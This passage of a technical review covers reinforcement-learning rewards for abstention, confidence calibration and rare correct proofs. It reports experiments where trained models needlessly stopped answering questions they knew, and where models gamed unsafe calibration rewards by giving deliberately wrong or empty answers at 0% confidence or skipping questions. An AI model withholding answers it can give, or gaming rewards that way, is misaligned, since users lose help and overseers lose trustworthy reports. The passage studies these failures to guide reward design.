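The fourth step is surprising because the pull becomes tiny even though the model has drifted far. This happens because the other factor, p(1 − p), shrinks much faster than the drift grows. Che and colleagues measure drift by the change in ln(p/(1 − p)). If a model that began by answering 88% of the time now answers 50% of the time, it has drifted by 2.0 and the pull is 0.25 × 2.0, or 0.5. By the time it answers once in ten thousand tries, it has drifted by 11.2, and the pull is only about 0.001.

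The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, in three runs. For 500 questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had suppressed answering without removing the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast but recovered after about 6,000 steps.

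Che and colleagues built the training set so that answering everything would lose points, and they required the model's first token to be either an answer marker or a refusal. Their experiment shows that collapse can happen to a model that can answer the questions correctly, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training runs collapse. In their analysis, collapse requires that answering everything loses points, that questions share settings, and that the model chooses whether to abstain during training. They suggest that some other groups avoided collapse because their questions were easier for the model.

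### How large a penalty a model can bear

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predicted the penalty at which a model would stop answering. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below 2.34 and tested it on 500 new problems.

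| Penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

According to the simple calculation, the model should stop answering at 1.25 times the threshold penalty. It kept answering because training also made it better at mathematics. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, so answering became the better choice again before the model had stopped doing it. The race in the paper's title is between this rise in accuracy and the decline in answering. At four times the threshold penalty, accuracy needed to reach 90% but reached only 80% and 77% in the two runs. The model stopped answering, even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model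 that applied the threshold to each problem separately would have kept answering those.

Accuracy rose about as much at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing, so the gain did not come just from skipping hard problems. The exact point of collapse is uncertain because there were only one or two runs per penalty.

The race suggests starting with mild terms and tightening them once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on a logic task where the safe option was to claim without proof that a statement could be derived. Three runs that began on mild terms gave the honest verdict on 78–82% of the test problems where the statement could not be derived, compared with 20–47% for three runs that had tight terms from the start. They did not test the schedule on abstention.

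### Making a model heed the threshold

Kalai and colleagues want a model to adjust to whatever threshold the question states. Standard GRPO makes this hard to teach because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one error, the error's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A lone correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Che and colleagues show that, once answers become rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever penalty the developer intended. In the running example, a developer who set t to 0.75 so that the model would withhold B at a credence of 0.6 would instead be training it to give B.

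He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that most groups contain only one or two different scores, and that when there are two, the size of the penalty always cancels out. This probably explains why an earlier attempt to train on stated thresholds produced a model that ignored them. The researchers dropped the division and gradually scaled down all the scores at high thresholds, so that penalties of 9 would not outweigh everything else. This scaling doesn't change the threshold, because every score at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number.

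A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 30,000 questions, with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So penalties for wrong answers don't have to make a model abstain on everything, and one model can serve users with different needs. But 81% is well short of the 90% required at the strictest setting, so the model still answered some questions when it should have abstained.

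### Charging for needless silence

A developer who worries that a model will say "I don't know" too often can penalize that response directly. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mix of answerable questions and questions that cannot be answered because, for example, a necessary fact is missing. On the unanswerable questions, the model earned credit for saying "I don't know" and more for correctly explaining what was missing. On the answerable ones, they varied the score for saying "I don't know".

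| Score for "I don't know" on an answerable question | Answerable questions right | Needless "I don't know" | "I don't know" on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 1 raised accuracy on answerable questions by 11 points but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 14 points. Half that penalty did nearly as well on the answerable questions.

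The penalty did not make the answers less reliable. The share of attempted questions answered correctly was 72% both without a penalty and with the full one. The unpenalized model was therefore withholding answers that would have been about as good as those it gave, rather than mainly bad guesses.

The method has two drawbacks. Someone has to label in advance which questions have answers. And on the questions that do, a wrong answer scored 0 while "I don't know" scored −1, so the model had an incentive to guess. It learns to recognize when a fact is missing, rather than when it doesn't know the answer.

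Gao and colleagues use the model's own samples instead of labels to decide how to score "I don't know". It scores 1 if no response in the group is correct and −1, the same as an error, otherwise. When they combined this rule with a first stage that partly used the plain reward, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly, abstained on 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong. Compared with the fixed penalty, correct answers rose by about 8 percentage points and errors by about 5.

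This protects a correct answer that the model rarely samples, because a single success is enough to make abstaining score worse. It also encourages guessing at lower confidence. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, then before GRPO rescales the scores, answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above about 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the fixed penalty.

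### Are correct low-prior answers the first to go?

None of these studies measures how many people would give each answer, so we don't know whether penalties make models stop giving correct unpopular answers before correct popular ones. A test would have to compare questions where the popular answer is right with questions where it is wrong, matched by how often the model answered them correctly before training.

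There is some indirect evidence about answers that are rare among the model's own samples. In Bottman and Oblomkov's run at 1.25 times the threshold penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. It should abstain more often on doubtful problems, but these figures include abstentions that replaced errors, so they don't show how many correct answers were lost. At four times the threshold penalty, the model abstained on every problem. Liang and colleagues' figures also suggest a loss of good and doubtful answers alike.

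Training may discourage rare correct answers more than common ones. If one response in 20 is correct, a group of eight contains no correct response about two times in three, and every such group that includes an abstention pushes the model toward abstaining. Groups with no correct response almost never occur when half the responses are correct.

Raising the reward for abstaining can add to the problem. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried this on questions where most attempts failed. In a group with one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.89 if abstentions score 0. Their formula raises the abstention score to 0.5, which lifts the group average and cuts that advantage to 1.26. In their experiment, this version was 0.76 points less accurate than the fixed reward. The difference is small and comes from a single run of each,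 but the version with the raised reward was worse on 16 datasets and better on only 6. They then adjusted only the advantages of the abstentions, not the scores, so a rare correct answer keeps its full advantage.

A model that answers a question correctly once in 20 tries should say "I don't know" at a threshold of 0.5, so some abstention is appropriate. Abstaining is a loss when further training would have made the answer reliable. Llama's rise from 38.7% to 56.3% under the plain reward suggests that this was true of many answers on NaturalQuestions.

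### Applying the threshold after training

Developers can avoid this risk by always having the model answer in training and deciding afterwards which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B. None of their several changes to the reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain over three runs. For the other approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if that probability was above the threshold.

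They compared this selector with a filter based on the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. On a set of trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions and the filter to 20.2%. Of the answers shown, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. The selector's better confidence estimates thus let it show correct answers that the filter had hidden. Most of the additional answers came at the higher threshold, where the filter let through only two of 2,000 answers.

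The gain did not carry over well to a second set of questions, where 43% of the answers the selector showed were wrong. Abstaining every time would have scored better.

With this arrangement, the model still produces answer B at a credence of 0.6. A user who asks for 75% reliability won't see it, but a user who sets the threshold at 0.5 will. This works only if the system's estimate for B is close to 0.6. Che and colleagues also recommend applying the threshold after training, and training the model to report that estimate with every answer.

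## Scoring the stated confidence along with the answer

A developer who wants a model to report its confidence with every answer has to reward honest reports. One way is to score both the answer and the stated confidence. The model can then give an unpopular answer it is unsure of and state a low confidence, instead of asserting it outright or withholding it. LatGPT, for example, could have answered that the earth moves and put its confidence at 30%.

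### How RLCR works

Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses what could be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

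At 60% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one loses 0.36. At 95%, a correct answer earns almost 1 and a wrong one loses 0.90. Raising the confidence from 60% to 95% adds 0.16 to the reward for a correct answer and 0.54 to the penalty for a wrong one.

The two parts of the reward might seem to conflict. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given what the model can work out. The first part of the reward is worth p on average, and the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

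p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Whatever answer the model gives, q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. So the model does best by stating its honest confidence, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be correct. An answer that is certainly wrong earns 0, less than any answer with some chance of being right.

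In the running example, the expected rewards are:

| Answer and stated confidence | Credence in B 0.6 | Credence in B 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| A, honest | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| B at 95% | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| B at 100% | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| A at 90%, copying the crowd | −0.09 | 0.45 |

At a credence of 0.6 in B, answering B with honest confidence has an expected score 0.20 higher than answering A with honest confidence, the same gap as under the plain 1-or-0 reward. The gaps are always equal when there are two possible answers, because if p is the credence in B, p² − (1 − p)² and p − (1 − p) both equal 2p − 1. Scoring the confidence therefore doesn't weaken the incentive to choose the better answer, and it also penalizes bluffing.

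As with the plain reward, a correct B gets no bonus for being unpopular, but the model gains by learning where the consensus is weak. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers, and the consensus is right on 80. A model that always repeats the consensus at 80% confidence scores 100 × 0.8², or 64 points. Now suppose it learns to identify ten questions on which the consensus is right only half the time. It states 50% confidence on those and scores 2.5 points. On the other 90, the consensus is right 75 times, so the model states 83% and scores 62.5 points. Its total rises to 65, although its answers are not yet any more accurate. Under the plain reward, it would still score 80.

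The incentive is much weaker for answers that are unlikely to be right. If the model's best answer to a hard question has a 5% chance of being right, giving it with an honest confidence earns 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.05 under the plain reward, so the model loses almost no reward by writing nonsense instead.

### Why the log score fails here

The proof doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. If the log score replaces the Brier score, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Stating honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. But a model with credence 0.6 in B earns −0.07 on average by answering B and stating that confidence, and it could earn 0 by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model gives its best real answer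 less than about a 65% chance of being right, as it would for many correct minority answers.

Under a safe rule, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one given with the same stated confidence. To see why this matters, suppose the model's stated confidence q equals its honest confidence p, and p rises slightly. A small change in q makes no difference to the average reward, because q is already at its best value. The average reward changes only because the answer is right a little more often, so it rises only if being right earns more than being wrong at that confidence. Under RLCR, being right earns 2p more. Under the log version, a model that states 10% confidence earns more for a wrong answer (−0.11) than for a right one (−1.30).

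A bigger bonus for correct answers doesn't help unless the penalty is also capped, because the log penalty for being right grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) caps it by scoring any stated probability below a small floor as if it were at the floor, and does the same near 1. With a floor of 1%, a correctness bonus of ln 99, or about 4.6, would be enough. But the model then has no reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

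The weight on the Brier score also affects whether the reward is safe. RLCR uses the largest safe weight. If the Brier score counted double, an honest answer would earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are safe in general.

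The log score is a problem because it penalizes right answers given with low confidence, not because it penalizes confident errors heavily. One of the rules that Tan and colleagues test keeps the heavy penalty for confident errors but never penalizes a right answer. A correct answer earns q, and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). A wrong answer at 95% confidence then loses 2.05, more than twice as much as under RLCR, and the loss has no upper limit. The likeliest answer, given with honest confidence, still earns the most on average. This rule would suit a developer whose main worry is reckless contrarianism. Its drawback is that overstating confidence lowers the expected score more than understating it by the same amount, whereas RLCR penalizes both equally. Models trained with rules that penalize overstatement more tended to be less confident than models trained with other rules.

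Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention thresholds. The RLCR reward is a weighted average of the rewards for answering or abstaining at every threshold t, with weight 2(1 − t). A model that states 60% confidence is scored as if it answered at every threshold below 0.6 and abstained at every threshold above it.

### Do models exploit the loophole?

Damani and colleagues built a task in which the loophole was easy to find. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and state 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of only 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 nearly every time, with zero accuracy and perfect calibration.

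They also tried the Brier score with no reward for correctness, starting from a model that had already learned to answer well. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the training only to the text after the answer, the model stayed accurate.

The danger is less clear on realistic questions. Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors when they used the log version on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The log version's accuracy was slightly lower than RLCR's, at 59.5% compared with 62.1%. However, Tan and colleagues found that models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes exploited them on practical datasets by giving up on some questions and answering the rest. This is harder to notice than a total collapse, and it is most likely on questions where the model is unsure of its best answer.

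### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with the plain reward, and with a second model trained to estimate whether the plain-reward model's answers were correct. The last two columns show averages over six test sets on other subjects.

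| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar subjects, its calibration error was half as large as with the plain reward, but the remaining 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still large.

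The results in mathematics were similar. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the plain reward. The gain was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Calibration improved partly because the models lowered their confidence overall. We can measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking how often the correct one has the higher confidence. On HotpotQA this was 50% with the plain reward, no better than chance, and 69% with RLCR. In mathematics RLCR reached 67%, while the separate second model reached 78%. These figures also combine popular and unpopular answers. A model could be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident whenever it disagrees with most people, and the experiments did not test for this.

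The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When the researchers asked the plain-reward model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they let the RLCR model skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A model they trained with half credit for abstaining had a calibration error of 0.31 when asked for its confidence afterwards, since that reward trains a model only to judge whether its confidence is above one half.

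Trustworthy confidences can also help a minority answer win a vote. Suppose seven of ten samples answer A at 20% confidence and three answer B at 70%. A majority vote picks A, but weighting each vote by its confidence makes B win by 2.1 to 1.4. Averaged over seven test sets, this weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote.

### Correctness minus the model's own probability

RLCR gives little reward for a correct answer that the model doubted. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 10% earns 0.19. Another reward scheme gives its largest rewards for such answers. The model assigns a probability to every option on a list and samples one. Its reward is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability it assigned to that option.

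The reward is therefore highest for correct answers given with low confidence and lowest for wrong answers given with high confidence. A correct answer earns 0.9 at a confidence of 0.1, but only 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9. A wrong answer loses 0.1 at a confidence of 0.1 and 0.9 at a confidence of 0.9.

It comes from work on typed decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. TypeSafe trains its commercial model, Jev, with an unpublished method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Anthony Maio's open reimplementation, eve-rlcd, uses the reward above. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that training with this reward is equivalent, on average, to training with the Brier score.

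Let p_a be the probability the model gives to option a, and let y_a be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the model's settings that raises a quantity fastest. The basic reinforcement learning update samples an option a and moves the settings along ∇ln p_a, in proportion to the reward.

1. The model samples option a with probability p_a, so the average update is the sum over all options of p_a(y_a − p_a)∇ln p_a.
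2. Since ∇ln p_a equals ∇p_a divided by p_a, the first p_a cancels. What remains is the sum of (y_a − p_a)∇p_a.
3. The Brier score for the whole list is the sum of (p_a − y_a)². Its gradient is −2 times the sum in step 2.

The average update is therefore minus half the gradient of the Brier score, which is equivalent to lowering the Brier score directly at half the speed. The cancellation in step 2 keeps the bonus for surprise from encouraging recklessness, because the model's low chance of sampling an improbable correct answer offsets the large reward for it.

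Suppose the evidence supports B at 0.6, meaning that B is correct on 60% of questions like this one. The average rewards then depend on where the model starts:

| Model's current probability of B | Average reward for sampling B | Average reward for sampling A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the crowd's share) | +0.50 | −0.50 | rises |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.95 | −0.35 | +0.35 | falls |

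If the evidence supports B at only 0.3, the same process stops at 0.3, whereas tripling the reward for unpopular answers would have pushed the model all the way to B. But surprise is measured relative to the model's own probability, so a model that is 90% sure of an answer most people reject gets only 0.1 for being right.

The trainer has to treat the reward as a fixed number in each update. If it maximized the average reward, including the effect of p_a on the reward, the model would settle at 0.55 when the evidence supports 0.6, and at 0.4 when it supports 0.3. The trainer also has to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Gan, Lee and Kang point out in *SanSi* (2026). With two options, the division cancels the size of the reward, as it did with the penalty for errors. Since the correct option always scores higher, the update becomes the same as under the plain reward.

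### Testing it against direct scoring

Gan and colleagues trained two versions of a typed decision model with 1.4 billion parameters. Both first spent 200 steps learning from the correct answers, with a penalty equal to the sum of the log and Brier scores. One version then continued this training, while the other switched to sampling 32 answers per question and learning only from the new reward. The test had 10,027 questions from 59 sources, and the figures are averages over three runs.

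| Measure | Direct scoring | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Wrong with at least 80% confidence | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Firm answer despite missing evidence | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. Calibration was better with the new reward in all three runs, but the model gave firm answers more often when it lacked the evidence it needed. Sampling may not explain the whole gain in calibration, because the direct version also used the log score. When Gan and colleagues trained the direct version on the log score alone, its calibration error rose to 0.104.

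If the correct answer is on file, there is little reason to sample. Antunes and colleagues score the probabilities directly, because this has the same optimum without the noise from sampling. The sampled reward is useful when the trainer learns only how the chosen action turned out. For example, a legal office that sends a court letter to one department finds out whether that department was the right one, but if it was wrong, the office doesn't learn which one was right.

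Other decision models obtain a proper score in different ways. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) has the model draw 32 answers and compares them with one observed outcome. The reward is twice the share of draws that match the outcome, minus the share of pairs of draws that agree with each other. The subtracted term penalizes the model for putting all its weight on one answer. If the model's credence in B is 0.6, honest sampling scores 0.52 on average, always drawing B scores 0.20, and copying the crowd scores 0.02.

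The open model Laya instead adds random noise to its outputs and applies a proper score to the noisy versions. Laya trains on a direct log score at the same time, and *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) points out that the noisy reward gradually outweighs it.

These methods need a list of options. On an open question, a model that reasons at length can reach the same answer by many routes, and Damani and colleagues consider it impractical to list and score every possible answer. RLCR instead asks the model to state one number, its confidence in the answer it gives.

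### Several answers, each with its own confidence

An RLCR model still gives only one answer, so on an open question the reader may never hear of B. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to list several different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list, minus the average squared error of the confidences. Where only one answer can be right, an extra reward for correct formatting makes the confidences sum to no more than 100%.

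In the running example, the model would list A at 70% and B at 30%, so the reader sees B at three times the crowd's 10%. Because both answers are on the list, the model can earn more only by improving the confidences. The honest list earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for copying the crowd's 90% and 10%, and 0.37 for a reckless list with B at 95% and A at 5%.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming problems. They compared the lists with repeated samples from an RLCR model trained to give one answer.

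| Task | Training | Average number of correct answers per set | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Diagnosis | Several answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | Several answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| Programming | Several answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

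The lists contained more correct answers on every task and took less than half as much text. For the models trained to give several answers, the single answer in the table is the first on the list. In diagnosis, that first answer was right 12 percentage points less often than the one-answer model's, so an application that shows only one diagnosis would do better with the one-answer model. A doctor deciding which tests to order might still prefer the list.

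Asking for several answers was not enough alone. When the researchers gave the one-answer model the same instruction on the diagnosis task, its sets contained 0.49 correct answers on average, fewer than when they sampled it repeatedly.

The method reduces the damage from lost diversity, since the reader no longer has to draw many samples hoping to see B. But the list is short, with only three answers in the diagnosis task. The reward favours listing the answers the model rates most likely, so a correct answer that it ranks fourth still doesn't appear.

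## A bonus for rare correct proofs

In formal mathematics, a model can write hundreds of proofs of a theorem and needs only one to pass, because a program can check them all. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck rely on this checking to give larger rewards for correct proofs that the model was unlikely to write. They check proofs with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. A proof that Lean rejects gets no reward, however unusual it is.

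### What GRPO did to rare proofs

He, Fried and Welleck started with a DeepSeek model that could already prove some theorems in Lean. They trained it with standard GRPO on 9,600 theorems, nearly all of which an earlier system had proved through a compute-intensive search. The model went through the set once, making 32 attempts at each theorem.

They then measured *pass@N*, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, on 200 other theorems. GRPO raised pass@N substantially for N up to 16. At the largest values of N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

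If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of proving it at least once in N attempts, called pass@N, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. GRPO's cap on updates stops training from pushing a response's probability up once it has risen by about 20%. If training raised the probability of every correct proof by that much, a theorem that the model proves half the time would go from 50% to 60% at pass@1, but its pass@512 was already almost 100%. A theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts would hardly change at pass@1, but its pass@512 would rise from 63% to 70%. Gains at large N therefore have to come from proofs that the model rarely writes.

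To see whether GRPO raised the probability of such proofs, the researchers took the first 800 training theorems and compared the model before and after training:

1. They sorted each theorem's 32 attempts from most to least probable under the original model.
2. At each rank, they kept only the correct proofs.
3. They calculated the share of these whose probability was higher after training.

They used ranks because the raw changes in probability contained extreme outliers. The share was high for the most probable correct proofs and close to zero for the rarest. They call this *rank bias* and found it again in a toy problem with 128 possible actions.

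The result is surprising because GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20% also takes less probability away from other responses than raising a common proof's by 20%. He, Fried and Welleck suspect that the optimizer, which turns advantages into changes to the model, is responsible, but they did not isolate the cause.

### The reward formula

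Their *unlikeliness reward* for a proof is

r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G).

R is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. G is the number of attempts, 32 here. If we count ranks from 0 for the most probable attempt to 31 for the least probable, the rewards are:

- Most probable attempt, correct: 1 − 0.25 × 32/32 = 0.75
- Least probable attempt, correct: 1 − 0.25 × 1/32 = 0.99
- Any wrong attempt: 0

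The bonus works by lowering the reward for common proofs. Suppose that only the most and least probable of the 32 attempts are correct. Under standard GRPO, each has an advantage of 3.87. With the bonus, the common proof's advantage falls to 3.27 and the rare one's rises to 4.40, while the wrong attempts stay at −0.26.

On easy theorems, the discount can even cause training to make a correct proof less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most probable proof, which earns 0.75, has a negative advantage. The researchers skip theorems on which all attempts succeed or all fail, so the discount affects training only when some attempts are correct and others are not.

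In the running example, this reward would change the model's choice only slightly. Suppose the model rarely answers B, so a correct B earns nearly 1 and a correct A earns 0.75. If c is the model's credence in B, then B has the higher expected reward when c is greater than 0.75(1 − c), that is, when c is above 0.43. The model should still answer B when c is 0.6 and A when c is 0.3. Tripling the reward for unpopular answers lowered the threshold to 0.25, which made the model answer B when c was 0.3.

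### Results in Lean

The table counts a theorem as solved if any of the 32 attempts during training succeeded. Each theorem appeared only once, so the model had not learned from it before attempting it. The number of steps is how many times the optimizer adjusts the model on each batch of attempts.

| Training | Steps per batch | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | none | 7,707 | none |
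| Standard GRPO | 1 | 7,860 | 153 |
| GRPO with more steps | 2 | 8,008 | 301 |
| GRPO with more steps | 3 | 8,006 | 299 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 | 316 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 | 358 |

The best variant more than doubled the gain from standard GRPO. It also reversed the rank bias, so rare correct proofs became more likely to gain probability than common ones. On the 200 held-out theorems, the reward raised pass@N at large N but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The discount on common proofs of easy theorems may explain those drops.

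Another fix is to take more steps per batch and keep the reward unchanged. The first step pushes the common proofs up to GRPO's cap, so later steps can move only the proofs still below it, mostly the rare ones. With only a second step added, the model solved 15 fewer theorems than with only the new reward, a difference too small to show which fix is better. But each extra step added about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise took 190, and training became unstable at four steps.

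Every variant except standard GRPO also penalized drift from the original model five times as strongly. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone prevented the decline at large N but brought little improvement over the original model.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same starting model and data, but trained for about three passes and used a slightly different version of GRPO. They found the same problem, with the original model overtaking the GRPO model at 16 attempts. On one theorem they examined, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. In their runs, the unlikeliness reward raised pass@1 above the original model's but left pass@256 about the same, and a stronger drift penalty had a similar effect. There is therefore better evidence that the reward prevents a loss of rare proofs than that it helps a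 model find new ones.

### Why training favours answers that are already likely

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove two propositions about a simplified version of this training.

They call the first one selection bias. Training can reinforce a correct response only if the model samples it, so a more likely response has a better chance of being reinforced.

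The second, reinforcement bias, occurs even if the trainer knows every correct response. Training with a drift penalty, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the probability of each correct response by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a correct response at 20% gains ten percentage points and one at 2% gains one.

Reinforcement bias does not by itself make correct answers less varied, since the first response was ten times as likely as the second before training and still is afterwards. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore think the ideal result is a good target and that the problem is how training approaches it. Their method aims for the original model's distribution with the wrong responses removed. One parameter can be adjusted to favor either pass@1 or pass@256, but no value was best for both.

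Actual training moves in small steps, and these do widen the gap between common and rare correct responses. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that the expected update to a correct response is proportional to its current probability. A response that appears ten times in a group is reinforced ten times as often as one that appears once. A response that doesn't appear loses probability to those that do.

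Selection bias cannot explain the Lean measurements, because the model had sampled every proof that He, Fried and Welleck ranked. A more plausible explanation is that training reinforces rare proofs less often than common ones. It reinforces a rare proof once, and the updates for later theorems then reinforce more common ways of proving things.

### Charging more for unusual errors

Gai and colleagues' remedy, Differential Smoothing, adjusts each response's advantage according to its probability π, with different rules for correct and wrong responses:

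- Correct: add −0.03 × ln π, which is larger when the response is rare.
- Wrong: subtract −0.01 × ln π, so a rare error loses more than a common one.

These are the weights they used for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A correct response gains 0.07 if its probability was 10% and 0.21 if it was 0.1%. A wrong response loses 0.02 or 0.07. (Long written solutions have much smaller probabilities than these, so the real adjustments are larger.)

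Differential Smoothing gives unusual responses a larger reward when they are right and a larger penalty when they are wrong. It therefore penalizes a form of recklessness that the unlikeliness reward does not, since the unlikeliness reward gives zero to bizarre and common errors alike. But "unusual" means unusual for the model, so a popular misconception that the model seldom repeats would also get the larger penalty.

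Gai and colleagues also tested rewarding variety without checking correctness, by adding a common bonus for randomness to GRPO. In Countdown, where problems had 15.7 different correct solutions on average, the bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4%. When few answers are right, most of the extra variety consists of errors, and the bonus lowered pass@8 by 6% on mathematics problems, which had 3.7 solutions, and by 9% on logic puzzles, which had 1.5.

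Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, Differential Smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2–2.9% and pass@64 by 0.5–6.7% over plain GRPO. In a comparison of up to 8,192 attempts per problem, plain GRPO ended 3.8 points below the untrained model, while Differential Smoothing ended 1.6 points above it.

### Paying for rare strategies

A proof can be improbable just because it uses odd variable names. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reward unusual ideas instead. For example, one can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula or by factoring the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). Two solutions that use the formula count as the same strategy even if their algebra is laid out differently.

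The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a larger model from the same family sorts them by strategy. A separate check determines which are correct. The trainer then divides each solution's advantage by the number of solutions that share its strategy, raised to a power between 0 and 1.

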